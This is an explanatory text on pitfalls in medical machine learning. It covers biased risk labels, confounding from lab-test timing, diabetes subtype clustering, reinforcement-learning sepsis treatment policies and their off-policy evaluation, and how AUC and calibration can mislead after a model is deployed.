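Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who qualify automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. As NIHCM's *Research Insights* explains, they simulated this by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. That requires knowing how ill everyone turned out to be, which can't be known in advance. The estimate therefore doesn't show the effect of a better label, although people often cite it as if it did.

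The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers to test a new label that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. The new label reduced the excess illness of Black patients at a given score by 84%. The fix took fairly little work because the inputs and the general method could stay the same.

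A score that measured need perfectly could still recommend the wrong patients. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that a health system wants to find the patients who would benefit most from the programme, and assumes that these are the patients with the greatest needs. A patient with advanced disease may need a lot of help but gain little from another phone call from a nurse. Testing the assumption would require comparing similar patients with and without the programme.

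### The hour of a blood test

A model's inputs can have the same fault as its label. A laboratory result exists only because a doctor had a reason to order the test at that moment, so it reflects the doctor's judgment as well as the patient's body.

Agniel and colleagues measured how much information the ordering of a test carries. They used the records of all 669,452 eligible patients seen at two Boston hospitals in one year and tried to predict who would be alive three years later. For each of 272 kinds of test, they built small models from the patient's age, sex and race plus either the test's result or its timing, which included the hour, the day of the week and the time since the patient last had the same test, if there was an earlier one.

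Patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am had a three-year survival rate of 85.4%. Patients tested at 4 pm did better even when their count was abnormal, with 93.0% surviving if it was low and 91.4% if it was high. Doctors rarely order blood tests at 4 am for patients they aren't worried about. Survival differed even more by the time between tests. Of patients with a normal count less than a day after their previous test, 78.9% survived, compared with more than 95% of those with an abnormal count who had gone at least a year without the test.

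Either the timing or the result improved the predictions for 174 tests, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of them (68%). This figure comes from models that used two consecutive tests, so it depends heavily on the time between them. With a single test, the result was the best predictor about as often as the hour was. Agniel and colleagues also kept the models deliberately simple. They showed that a developer who feeds raw records into a model may get something quite different from a model of the disease, but not that timing would predict better than everything a doctor knows about a patient.

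A risk score that depends on the hour of a blood test can be accurate, even though the hour does nothing to the patient and a clinician may call the score nonsense. Doctors order tests at 4 am because they are worried, and they usually worry for good reasons. The score is less useful as advice, because an alert that depends on a doctor's own orders usually adds little to what she already suspects and may miss the patient nobody has thought to test. It may also fail if the hospital reschedules its blood draws.

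When Agniel and colleagues changed the label from survival to readmission within 30 days, a test's timing still predicted the outcome better than its result did for 56 of 70 tests (80%). The problem is in the inputs, so developers have to deal with it there. They can leave the timing out, but traces of it remain in the record of which tests a patient has had. *Biases in electronic health record data* recommends modelling the ordering process explicitly, because it contains real information. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a more recent model whose developers ran control analyses to measure how much of its performance came from the pattern of testing.

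Researchers can also mistake the effects of hospital routine for biology. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a 2024 review, describes a daily rhythm in the glucose levels of critically ill patients. Scientists first attributed the rhythm to the body clock, but later work traced at least part of it to more frequent sampling of sicker patients.

### Disease subtypes found by clustering

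Some medical software uses no labels. A clustering program sorts patients into groups with similar measurements, and its users may treat the groups as types of disease. The most common method, k-means, starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each patient to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its patients, and repeats until nothing changes. If the user asks for four groups, it will produce four, even when the measurements don't form distinct groups.

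With no label to check against, analysts use internal indices, which measure how neat the groups are. A common one is the silhouette score. For patient i, let a(i) be the average distance to the other patients in the same cluster, and b(i) the average distance to the patients in the nearest other cluster. Then

s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max{a(i), b(i)}.

The score runs from −1 to 1, and the index for the whole clustering is the average of all patients' scores. A patient at an average distance of 2 from her own cluster and 5 from the nearest other cluster scores (5 − 2)/5 = 0.6.

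The formula uses only distances between recorded measurements. Suppose two hospitals pool their glucose readings, but the first uses mmol/L and the second uses mg/dL, which gives numbers 18 times as large. The average reading is 7 at the first hospital and 126 at the second, a difference of 119. Two patients from the same hospital typically differ by 2 at the first and 36 at the second. A typical patient therefore scores (119 − 2)/119 ≈ 0.98 at the first hospital and (119 − 36)/119 ≈ 0.70 at the second. With equal numbers of patients, the average score is 0.84, which looks excellent, but the clusters are hospitals, not diseases. Even real separation is useless for treatment if both groups respond to the same drugs.

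Diabetes is the most discussed medical example. In 2018 Emma Ahlqvist and colleagues proposed five subgroups of adult diabetes, based on patients in southern Sweden. *Comparison between data-driven clusters and models based on clinical features* (2021) lists the six variables they used: age at diagnosis, body mass index (BMI), HbA1c (a measure of average blood glucose), estimates of insulin resistance and of how well the insulin-producing cells work, and an antibody that indicates autoimmune disease. Patients with the antibody formed one group by definition. Clustering divided the rest into severe insulin-deficient, severe insulin-resistant, mild obesity-related and mild age-related diabetes. The insulin-resistant group had a particularly high risk of kidney disease. Ahlqvist and colleagues suggested that the subgroups might help doctors choose drugs, but had not tested this.

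Dennis, Shields and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Disease progression and treatment response in data-driven subgroups of type 2 diabetes*. They repeated the clustering on data from ADOPT, a trial that had randomly assigned about 4,350 newly diagnosed patients to take metformin, a sulfonylurea or a thiazolidinedione. They found much the same five groups, then compared how well the groups and a few ordinary clinical features worked as predictors.

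| Task | Clusters | Simple features |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in HbA1c after the first year (variation explained) | 8% | 9%, from age at diagnosis alone |
| Chronic kidney disease (C-statistic, similar to AUC) | 0.58 | 0.90, from initial kidney function alone |
| HbA1c on each drug (variation explained) | 15–20% | 32–35%, from sex, age at diagnosis, BMI and HbA1c |
| Choosing a drug (HbA1c benefit added up over three years, mmol/mol) | 1.8 | 3.9, from the same four features |

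The last row matters most for treatment. Dennis and colleagues tested the rules they had learned from ADOPT on RECORD, a second trial of the same kinds of drug with about 4,450 patients. RECORD also assigned drugs at random, so some patients happened to get the drug that a rule would have picked, or one nearly as good, while others got a worse one. The difference in HbA1c between these two groups estimates the effect of following the rule. The estimate is imperfect because the groups contain somewhat different mixes of patients and the analysis adjusted only for their initial HbA1c. Even so, the four features did better at every cut-off the researchers tried.

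There is a mathematical reason to expect this. A patient's cluster c(x) is calculated from her features x, so it cannot contain any information that x lacks. For any outcome Y,

E[(Y − E[Y | x])²] ≤ E[(Y − E[Y | c(x)])²],

which means that the best prediction from the features is at least as accurate as the best prediction from the cluster. The same applies to treatment policies that sort patients into clustered states, as some sepsis policies do. The inequality is about ideal predictions, and with little data a few coarse groups can beat a badly fitted model. In this case the simple model won with fewer measurements than the clustering had used.

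Critics also doubt that the groups are separate diseases. When Dennis and colleagues assigned the ADOPT patients to clusters using the Swedish cluster centres instead of the trial's own, only 58% stayed in the same group. They contrast these groups with single-gene forms of diabetes, which sequencing can identify and which need different treatments. The groups also depend on which measurements are used. *Multi-omics subgroups associated with glycaemic deterioration in type 2 diabetes* (2024) describes subgroups based on molecular measurements. These also differed in how soon patients started insulin, but in one cohort they overlapped only slightly with the severe insulin-resistant group.

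Those who defend the clusters also have a reasonable case. Researchers have found similar clusters in Scandinavian, Chinese and American patients. Dennis and colleagues reply that this is unsurprising, because the same variables are probably correlated in the same way in most people with diabetes. But their own results show that the groups respond differently to drugs. They measured each drug's cumulative reduction in HbA1c over three years. In the insulin-resistant group, this was 19.2 mmol/mol for a thiazolidinedione and 16.1 for metformin. In the age-related group, it was only 9.1 for a thiazolidinedione, and the largest reduction was 16.1, for a sulfonylurea. *Type 2 Diabetes*, a 2019 review, accepts the practical appeal of predicting each outcome separately but sees possible benefits in recognising subcategories of the disease.

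The kidney result is also weaker evidence against the clusters than it appears in the table. The trial counted a patient as having chronic kidney disease once a measure of kidney function fell below 60. Someone who starts at 62 will cross that line sooner than someone who starts at 95, so the label partly records where the patient began. Only 22 patients in the insulin-resistant group developed the disease. After adjustment for initial kidney function, their estimated risk was 1.11 times that of the insulin-deficient group, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.53 to 2.35, so the true difference could be large. Both trials excluded people with damaged kidneys, but the Swedish study did not. Neither trial included the newer classes of diabetes drugs, to which the groups might respond differently.

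A doctor therefore has fairly good reason to reject the advice "insulin-resistant type, so prescribe a thiazolidinedione" because of her patient's age, sex, BMI and HbA1c, at least for these three kinds of drug. She would go too far if she dismissed the subgroups as meaningless, since they predict something about how patients fare. They may also help researchers look for causes, even if they turn out to be a poor way to choose drugs.

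## Sepsis treatment policies that withheld treatment from the sickest patients

Sepsis is an infection so severe that organs begin to fail. Besides giving antibiotics, intensive care doctors keep blood reaching the organs with intravenous fluids, which increase the volume of blood, and vasopressors such as norepinephrine, which raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Too little of either can leave the organs short of blood, but too much fluid also damages organs, and too high a blood pressure can cause bleeding or a stroke. Nobody knows the best doses, and doctors' practice varies widely.

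Several research groups have tried to learn better doses from hospital records. Many of the resulting programs, called treatment policies, sort patients into clusters, much as Ahlqvist and colleagues did with diabetes patients. Some policies recommended little or no treatment for the patients closest to death, and the usual way of scoring a policy on old records can miss this fault.

### How the AI Clinician chooses a dose

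The best-known sepsis policy is the AI Clinician. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, built it from 17,083 intensive care admissions in MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston teaching hospital, and tested it on 79,073 admissions from a second American database. They used reinforcement learning, which searches for the sequence of actions that earns the most reward over time.

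They divided each patient's record into 4-hour steps, covering up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis, and described each step with 48 variables such as vital signs, laboratory results and drug doses. They then used k-means to group the steps into 750 clusters, called "states". The policy gives the same advice for every patient in a given state. Two more states represent death and discharge.

Each step had 25 possible actions, combining five dose levels of fluid with five of vasopressor. For each treatment, the levels were no drug and the four quartiles of the doses that doctors had given.

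Next, Komorowski and colleagues counted which states followed each action. If doctors gave a certain dose to 200 patients in one state, and 40 of them were in state 300 four hours later, the model's probability for that transition is 20%. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, to limit the policy to treatments doctors used fairly often. The reward was +100 at the end of the record if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died, with no reward in between.

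The value of taking action a in state s is the average reward that follows:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γV(s′)].

The sum runs over every possible next state s′. T is the transition probability, R is the reward on reaching s′, and V(s′) is the value of that state under the current policy. The discount factor γ, set at 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. Policy iteration starts with random actions, calculates the value of every state, switches each state to the action with the highest Q, and repeats until nothing changes. This yields the best policy for the model, which is also the best policy for patients only if the transition probabilities accurately describe the effects of treatment.

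On the second database, Komorowski and colleagues estimated a median value of 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. It recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while the doctors gave them 17% of the time. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were closest to the recommended ones.

### Why a policy can learn to withhold treatment

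Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, trained their own policies on 19,275 sepsis patients from the same Boston database. Three of the AI Clinician's creators were co-authors. The policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with the most severe organ failure, which makes little clinical sense. Gottesman and colleagues explain that doctors treated most of these patients aggressively and many still died, so the records contain almost no information about what happens without aggressive treatment. The learning algorithm can then assign a higher value to a treatment that doctors rarely tried than to one with a known poor record.

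Chance alone can lead policy iteration to select a harmful dose that doctors rarely gave. Suppose half the patients in a severe state die on the standard dose, while 80% die on each of ten other doses, which doctors gave to only five patients each. Each of these ten doses has about a 6% chance of looking better than the standard dose because two or fewer of its five patients died. The chance that at least one of the ten looks better is about 45%, and policy iteration selects whichever dose looks best.

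More data would solve that problem but would not remove confounding by indication. Patients in the same state have similar records, but their doctors may have seen that some were sicker than others. A hypothetical state with 200 patients shows the effect.

| | Death rate if treated | Death rate if untreated | Number doctors treat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 milder patients | 8% | 10% | 10 |
| 100 sicker patients | 50% | 60% | 90 |

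Treatment helps both groups. But about 46 of the 100 treated patients die, compared with 15 of the 100 untreated, because doctors mostly treat the sicker patients. With a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, and no discounting, treatment has a value of about 8 and no treatment a value of 70. The policy therefore withholds treatment from everyone in the state, and deaths rise from about 61 to 70. Treating everyone would reduce them to 58.

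Intensive treatment looks dangerous here because doctors gave it to patients who were likely to die. This is the reverse of the asthma problem, where asthma looked safe because doctors treated asthmatic patients intensively. The policy is correct as a prediction, since untreated patients in this state did die less often, but following its advice would kill people.

The advice also depends heavily on how the program groups the patients. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 clusters, learned a policy, and repeated the process from four other random starting points. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. When they used 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%. These figures don't apply directly to the AI Clinician, which has 750 states, and some disagreements may have been between doses that were about equally good. Still, a doctor has little reason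 to defer to a recommended dose if rerunning the program on the same data would probably produce a different one.

A policy's recommendations also depend on which treatments it can choose from. In another test, Gottesman and colleagues let a policy decide only when to intubate a patient (put a breathing tube into the windpipe). It recommended intubation noticeably more often than doctors did, because it had identified patients who needed more care and intubation was the only care it could recommend. The overuse disappeared when the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to the options.

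### Scoring a policy on old records

Trying an untested policy on patients would be unethical, so developers estimate its value from the records of patients whose doctors made their own decisions. This is called off-policy evaluation. The AI Clinician's developers used a form of importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled the policy's advice. In its basic form, the estimated value for N patients is

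V̂ = (1/N) Σ wₙRₙ,

where Rₙ is the final reward for patient n. The patient's weight wₙ is a product over all the steps in the record:

wₙ = ∏ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_doctors(aₜ | sₜ).

The top of the fraction is the probability that the new policy would choose the action the patient received at step t, and the bottom is the probability that doctors would choose it.

In the invented state, doctors treat half of the patients. To evaluate the policy of treating nobody, the formula gives each untreated patient a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 and each treated patient a weight of zero. The policy's estimated value is 70, compared with 39 for the doctors' own decisions, but its true value is 30. The evaluation has the same flaw as the training because it uses the same states and assumes that the patients within each state are alike. A test at another hospital would probably have this flaw too, since doctors there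 also give more treatment to sicker patients.

As with the pneumonia records, the accuracy of the estimate depends on how fully the data record why doctors chose each treatment. Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical test can confirm that this record is complete, so someone who knows the disease has to judge whether an important factor is missing.

Even with perfect records, few patients would count. If a policy picks a single action in each state, a patient whose doctor departed from it even once gets a weight of zero. Suppose doctors match the policy 80% of the time, independently at each step, and a stay lasts 13 steps, the average in the data of Gottesman and colleagues. The proportion of patients who keep any weight is

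0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055,

or about 5.5%. If doctors match the policy 60% of the time, it is about 0.13%.

Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 test patients, but on average only 25 had nonzero weight in the evaluation. These patients' stays averaged 3.7 steps instead of 13, because a short stay gives a doctor few chances to disagree with the policy. Even for a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action, only 167 patients had nonzero weight.

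The AI Clinician's developers avoided zero weights by assuming, for the evaluation, that the policy recommended its chosen action 99% of the time and the other 24 actions 1% of the time in total. Every patient then keeps some weight, but often very little. For example, if doctors give the advised dose half the time and a particular other dose 30% of the time, a patient who gets that other dose at one step has less than a thousandth of the weight they would have had with the advised dose.

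Researchers can measure this concentration with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². Three patients with equal weights have an effective sample size of 3. If the weights are 100, 1 and 1, it is 1.04, so the estimate is little better than one based on a single patient.

Recent studies have the same problem. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports an effective sample size of 2.46 among 500 patients, even for a policy fitted to the doctors' own actions. It also cites an earlier study with an effective sample size of 3.33 among 2,531 admissions. For drugs that prevent clots after a stroke, *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) reports an effective sample size of 93.6 among 44,894 patients. That is 0.21%, while a common rule of thumb is at least 10%. A large database can therefore provide very little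 evidence about a policy that differs from normal practice.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues conclude in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019) that these methods will be most reliable for refining existing practice, because more patients' records can be used to evaluate a policy that is close to what doctors already do. Komorowski, Celi and Faisal also co-wrote those guidelines.

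### From a policy's value to a death rate

A value such as 84.5 is hard to judge until someone converts it into deaths. For an average stay of T steps and a mortality rate m, the 2018 paper by Gottesman and colleagues gives the approximation

V ≈ γᵀ × [100 × (1 − m) − 100 × m] = γᵀ × 100 × (1 − 2m).

They used a discount factor of 0.95. With 13 steps and their patients' mortality of 21%, the formula gives a value of 30, which agrees with their estimate for the doctors. If nobody died, the value would be about 51. But one of their methods, which calculates the value from a model of how patients change state, gave the learned policy a value of about 70. At 13 steps, that would require a mortality rate of −18%. Even if every patient survived, the average stay would have to fall to about seven steps for the policy to reach 70.

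The same rough conversion can be applied to the AI Clinician, again assuming stays of 13 steps. With the discount factor of 0.99, the doctors' value of 56.9 corresponds to a mortality of about 18%, close to the 16.4% who died in hospital, and the AI Clinician's 84.5 corresponds to about 2%. Komorowski and colleagues never claimed that their policy would save so many patients. They wrote that cutting sepsis mortality by a small percentage would save tens of thousands of lives a year, and that efforts to develop new treatments over the previous 10 to 15 years had all failed. A fall from 16% to 2% from better dosing of two old treatments is very hard to believe, so the estimate of 84.5 is probably far too high.

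Their other main result, that mortality was lowest when doctors' doses matched the advice, is also weak evidence. It comes from a U-shaped graph of mortality against the gap between the actual and recommended doses, with the lowest point near zero. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same graph for their own policy, for a policy of random doses, and for a policy of never treating anyone. All three produced a U, and for vasopressors the curves were indistinguishable. Most recommended doses are small on the scale of the graph, so a large gap usually means the patient received a large dose, whatever the policy recommended. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often.

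### The dispute over the published system

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed in one of the original paper's graphs that a policy of giving no drugs to anyone scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models that Komorowski and colleagues had built. In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, they wrote that this result "does not pass the smell test".

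They then rebuilt the system from the published description. Their version also scored well above the doctors, so they looked at its advice for individual patients. One patient's average blood pressure was below 65 mm Hg, the usual minimum target, for much of hours 20 to 35, and their version recommended no treatment.

Jeter and colleagues partly blamed the evaluation method, which gives almost no weight to a patient who died after receiving treatment the policy would not have given. They also criticised the original system's 4-hour steps. Vasopressors work almost immediately, so a patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover on the drug within a single step. The record may then show normal pressure alongside a vasopressor, and a policy could learn to give the drug to patients whose pressure is normal.

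The developers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, replied within months in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They objected that the rebuilt system was a different model trained on different patients. Jeter and colleagues had used 1-hour steps and only 5,366 patients. All of these patients had received both fluids and vasopressors, and 40% died. Excluding other patients removes the hard question of when to start a drug. The developers also called the single patient "cherry-picked" and pointed out that the patient's doctors had tolerated a pressure of 50 for more than 10 hours with little or no increase in vasopressor. Those doctors may have had a reason that the records don't show.

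The reply is right about this patient. But a single case can't show how common a fault is, even if it can give reason to look for one, and this case came from a different model than the published AI Clinician. No one in this exchange showed that the AI Clinician withheld treatment from the sickest patients. On average, it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave.

The reply's defence of the evaluation is less convincing. Komorowski and colleagues explain that the no-drug policy scored well because importance sampling discards every patient who received a drug, leaving only the healthiest. Gottesman and colleagues had found the same effect in their own tests. But the figure of 84.5 came from the same method. Komorowski and colleagues argue that the AI Clinician cannot have benefited from this effect, because it would then have recommended no drugs for most patients. That doesn't follow,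 because a policy can recommend plenty of drugs and still get most of its score from mildly ill patients, if those are the ones whose doctors happened to agree with it throughout. Settling the question would require checking which patients contributed most to the score.

Komorowski and colleagues also showed that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the system's recommended action more than 5% of the time. This gives some protection against recommendations based on a few patients who happened to do well. In the other 237 states, almost a third, doctors had chosen the recommended action at most 5% of the time.

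In a test of the model of how patients change state, 2.5 million simulated patients received the doctors' usual treatment. Their mortality was 22.47%, almost exactly the real 22.5%. This shows that the model predicts correctly, but it is little evidence that the model's advice is good. A model of the invented state with 200 patients would pass the same test perfectly but would still recommend withholding treatment from all of them.

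The two sides also disagreed about the goal. Jeter and colleagues wanted the system to earn some reward for keeping blood pressure up. Komorowski and colleagues replied that trials had found no difference in mortality between blood pressure targets, and that treatments which improve short-term measurements sometimes worsen survival. Their point is fair, and it means that a doctor who rejects the advice only because the pressure is 63 has a weaker case than she may think. Her case is much stronger if the pressure is 50 and there are signs of failing organs.

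Both sides agreed that nobody should use the system on patients yet. Komorowski and colleagues called it "nowhere near ready" to serve as a medical device.

### Adding safety rules

Some of the same researchers later checked the AI Clinician against rules that were independent of its own scores. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) used expert opinion and earlier studies to define four dangerous decisions, then counted how often doctors and the AI Clinician made each one in data from the Boston hospital. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, as a rough guide to whether a patient lacks fluid.

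| Dangerous decision | Times the situation arose | How often doctors made the decision |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid at very low blood pressure | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Maximum vasopressor at high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid when blood pressure and central venous pressure are both low | 661 | 53.8% |
| Maximum fluid when blood pressure is normal and the patient already has too much | 9,409 | 37.4% |

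The dataset contained 984,269 decision points. Doctors made one of the four decisions at 21,489 of them (2.2%), and the original AI Clinician recommended one at 20,079, or 6% fewer. It did better than the doctors on three of the four. The difference for the third row of the table was not statistically significant. In this test, the AI Clinician left dangerously low blood pressure untreated less often than doctors did, which is the most direct evidence on whether the published system neglected these patients.

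Festor and colleagues then trained a new policy, subtracting 30 points from the reward every time a doctor in the training data had made one of the four dangerous decisions. The new policy recommended a dangerous decision 18,929 times, 12% less often than the doctors made one.

The doctors' figures call for some caution, because doctors are very unlikely to have been wrong in more than half of all cases of very low blood pressure. Festor and colleagues found that doctors more often left low pressure untreated in patients who were less ill by other measures, and they acknowledge that the data probably include some dying patients for whom doctors had stopped active treatment. Some patients with brain injuries need high blood pressure, so the second decision can also be right. Part of the AI Clinician's lead may therefore come from recommending treatment that doctors had good reason to withhold.

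Many dangerous recommendations remained because a penalty only lowers an action's score, and the policy will still choose that action if the estimated benefit is large enough. A filter that blocked the four decisions would have removed all 18,929. It would also have blocked the justified exceptions, so a sensible version might require a doctor to confirm these decisions instead of blocking them. Neither the penalty nor the filter addresses a bad dose that falls outside the four definitions, and both depend on experts knowing in advance what to forbid.

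Festor and colleagues concluded that the added safety had not made the policy perform worse, but their value estimates are too implausible to support this. They estimated a value of 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the new one and 0 for the doctors. With rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death, these values would mean that almost nobody died under the original policy and that half of the doctors' patients died. In the Boston data for the original study, 90-day mortality was 18.9%.

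### When to start vasopressin

Doctors usually give norepinephrine first to patients in septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, and may add a second vasopressor called vasopressin. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues used reinforcement learning to decide only when to add vasopressin (*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, *JAMA*, 2025). They trained the policy on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and tested it mainly on 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals.

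The design avoids several of the earlier problems. The policy chooses between two actions every hour, instead of among 25 every four hours. The reward includes blood pressure, organ failure and other short-term measures as well as survival.

The learned rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of the patients, compared with the 31% who received it. It would have started the drug a median of four hours after the onset of shock instead of five, and when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when doctors' decisions agreed with the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

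The regression behind this odds ratio compares decisions hour by hour, so it can use patients whose treatment matched the rule only part of the time. This makes it more informative than an importance-sampling score based on a few patients. Kalimouttou and colleagues also checked for hidden bias by testing whether following the rule was associated with dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered period. No such association should exist, and they found none.

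But the result changed with the settings. It was no longer statistically significant with 2-hour steps or with equal weight on every part of the reward. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio moved to 0.91, and its confidence interval included 1. Doctors also seldom followed the rule exactly. Of 2,362 patients for whom both the rule and the doctors started vasopressin, only 338 (14%) received it in the hour the rule recommended.

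The researchers also couldn't rule out confounding. They calculated that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole difference if it changed both the chance of following the rule and the chance of death by a factor of about 1.46. The data didn't show where the infection was or how quickly doctors removed its source, for example by draining an abscess, and it seems possible that such factors had an effect that large. Kalimouttou and colleagues suggest that early vasopressin may be a sign of closer monitoring. If teams that monitor patients more closely start the drug sooner and also notice other problems sooner, their patients will do better even if the timing of vasopressin makes no difference.

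The advice is biologically plausible because patients in septic shock often have too little natural vasopressin. A subgroup analysis of an earlier randomised trial also suggested that the drug might work better in less severe shock. A doctor who sees the recommendation therefore has some reason to consider starting vasopressin earlier, but she also has good reason to decline if she knows something about the patient that isn't in the records. Kalimouttou and colleagues had not tested the rule prospectively, and call for randomised trials before anyone uses it at the bedside.

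Developers still judge new sepsis policies on old patient records. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) describes a policy that again chooses among 25 doses for patients in the Boston database and was not tested on live patients. The paper evaluates the policy partly by how often it agrees with the doctors. High agreement makes dangerous advice less likely, but a policy that always agreed with the doctors would get a perfect score on this measure without changing anyone's treatment.

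## What internal metrics measure and what external criteria test

Developers have judged most of the systems described so far by internal metrics, which are scores computed from the system's own kind of data and objective. An external criterion is a standard from outside them, such as known physiology or a trial result. Each measure in the table is reasonable to use, but it can miss a fault that would harm patients.

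| Measure | Kind | What it asks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | Internal | Do patients who had the outcome get higher scores than those who did not? | Whether past treatment produced the ranking |
| Calibration | Internal | Do predicted and observed frequencies agree? | How patients would fare under different care |
| Estimated policy value | Internal | How would a new policy have done, judging by old records? | Reasons for treatment that doctors did not write down |
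| Net benefit | Internal | Do the correct flags outweigh the false alarms at a given threshold? | Whether the action helps the flagged patients |
| External validation | External | Do the scores hold up in another place or time? | A distortion that all the hospitals share |
| Agreement with known physiology | External | Is what the model implies about the body believable? | Mistakes in what doctors believe |
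| Effect under changed treatment | External | How would the same patients do under each option? | Unrecorded differences between treated and untreated patients |
| Randomized trial | External | Do patients do better when clinicians have the system? | Harm to a small subgroup, or different results elsewhere |

Physiology is the easiest external criterion to apply, and it was enough to expose the flaw in the asthma rule. It is less useful for approving a model, since physiologically plausible ideas, such as aiming for a particular blood pressure in sepsis, often fail when tested.

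### Why external validation can pass a harmful model

External validation is good at finding faults specific to one hospital, such as a code that only its clerks use. But researchers usually compute the same scores as before from the same kind of records, so they will miss a distortion that every hospital shares.

In the invented pneumonia cohort, 95% of asthmatic patients got intensive care, and their recorded death rate was 6%. Suppose a second hospital gives intensive care to 90% of them. With the same death rates of 5% in intensive care and 25% at home, its records show

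0.90 × 5% + 0.10 × 25% = 7%.

That is still well below the 11% for other patients. The first hospital's model passes because it ranks the second hospital's patients correctly and its estimate for the asthmatics is off by only one percentage point. But it would send every asthmatic home, and testing it at more hospitals like these would not reveal the problem.

A hospital that gave intensive care to only half of its asthmatic patients would record a death rate of 15%, and the model would visibly fail there. So a developer who wants external validation to reveal confounding by treatment should look for a hospital where doctors treat patients differently, which is a much stronger test than a hospital in another city where they treat patients the same way.

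### Harmful predictions that come true

A model's scores can even improve because it harms patients. In another invented example, a hospital treats two groups of 100 patients each. A model flags one group as high risk, and 40 of them die, compared with 20 in the other group. The hospital decides that treatment is futile for flagged patients and withholds it. Deaths in the flagged group then rise to 70, while deaths in the other group stay at 20.

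With a yes-or-no flag, many of the pairs of patients that the AUC compares have the same score, and each tie counts as half. The AUC then equals the average of sensitivity (the share of deaths that the model flagged) and specificity (the share of survivors it did not flag).

| | Deaths | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 40 + 20 = 60 | 40/60 = 0.67 | 80/140 = 0.57 | 0.62 |
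| Flagged group untreated | 70 + 20 = 90 | 70/90 = 0.78 | 80/110 = 0.73 | 0.75 |

Thirty more patients die, and the AUC rises from 0.62 to 0.75. A hospital monitoring only the AUC would conclude that the model was working better than expected.

van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when this happens. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once a hospital acts on it, and harmful if some group of patients does worse than before. Their proofs cover a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature, one treatment and one outcome. Before the model arrived, the hospital treated everyone or no one. Afterwards it treats only the patients above a threshold, and the mix of patients stays the same.

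If the hospital reserves the treatment for patients with a good outlook, and the treatment never makes anyone worse, the AUC cannot fall, whether it was high or low to begin with. Whether the model does harm depends instead on whether the hospital has taken away a treatment that helped or added one that hurts. The invented hospital meets the conditions for both a stable or rising AUC and harm, and neither set of conditions depends on the AUC on past data. As van Amsterdam and colleagues point out, a high AUC therefore does not guarantee that the resulting policy will help, even if it comes from external validation.

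In this setting only one group's treatment changes, so a rising AUC means the gap between the groups has widened. Either patients with a good outlook are doing better or those with a poor outlook are doing worse, and someone who knows the old and new policies can tell which.

| Who gets the treatment now | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
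| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a poor outlook | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a poor outlook | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The last row includes a very common use of risk models, finding high-risk patients and starting to treat them. Suppose the invented hospital had at first treated no one, with the same 40 and 20 deaths, and then treated the flagged group and cut that group's deaths from 40 to 25. The AUC would fall from 0.62 to 0.54, and the hospital might well withdraw the model even though using it had prevented 15 deaths.

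Calibration behaves differently. For patients with features x, the change in their death rate after the hospital adopts the model is

(π_new(x) − π_old(x)) × (risk if treated − risk if untreated),

where π is 1 if the policy treats these patients and 0 if it does not. For the flagged group this is (0 − 1) × (40% − 70%), or 30 percentage points. If a model was calibrated before, it stays calibrated only if the product is zero for every group. That means the hospital either treats a group as it always did or has changed a treatment that makes no difference to them. van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model which is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions.

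The theorem is about exact calibration, though, and real tests can miss small changes. If a drug cuts a risk from 4.0% to 3.5%, a hospital could use a model to prescribe it, help some patients, and see no clear change in a calibration plot. Good calibration after deployment is therefore a reason to ask whether the model has changed anything, but only weak evidence that it hasn't.

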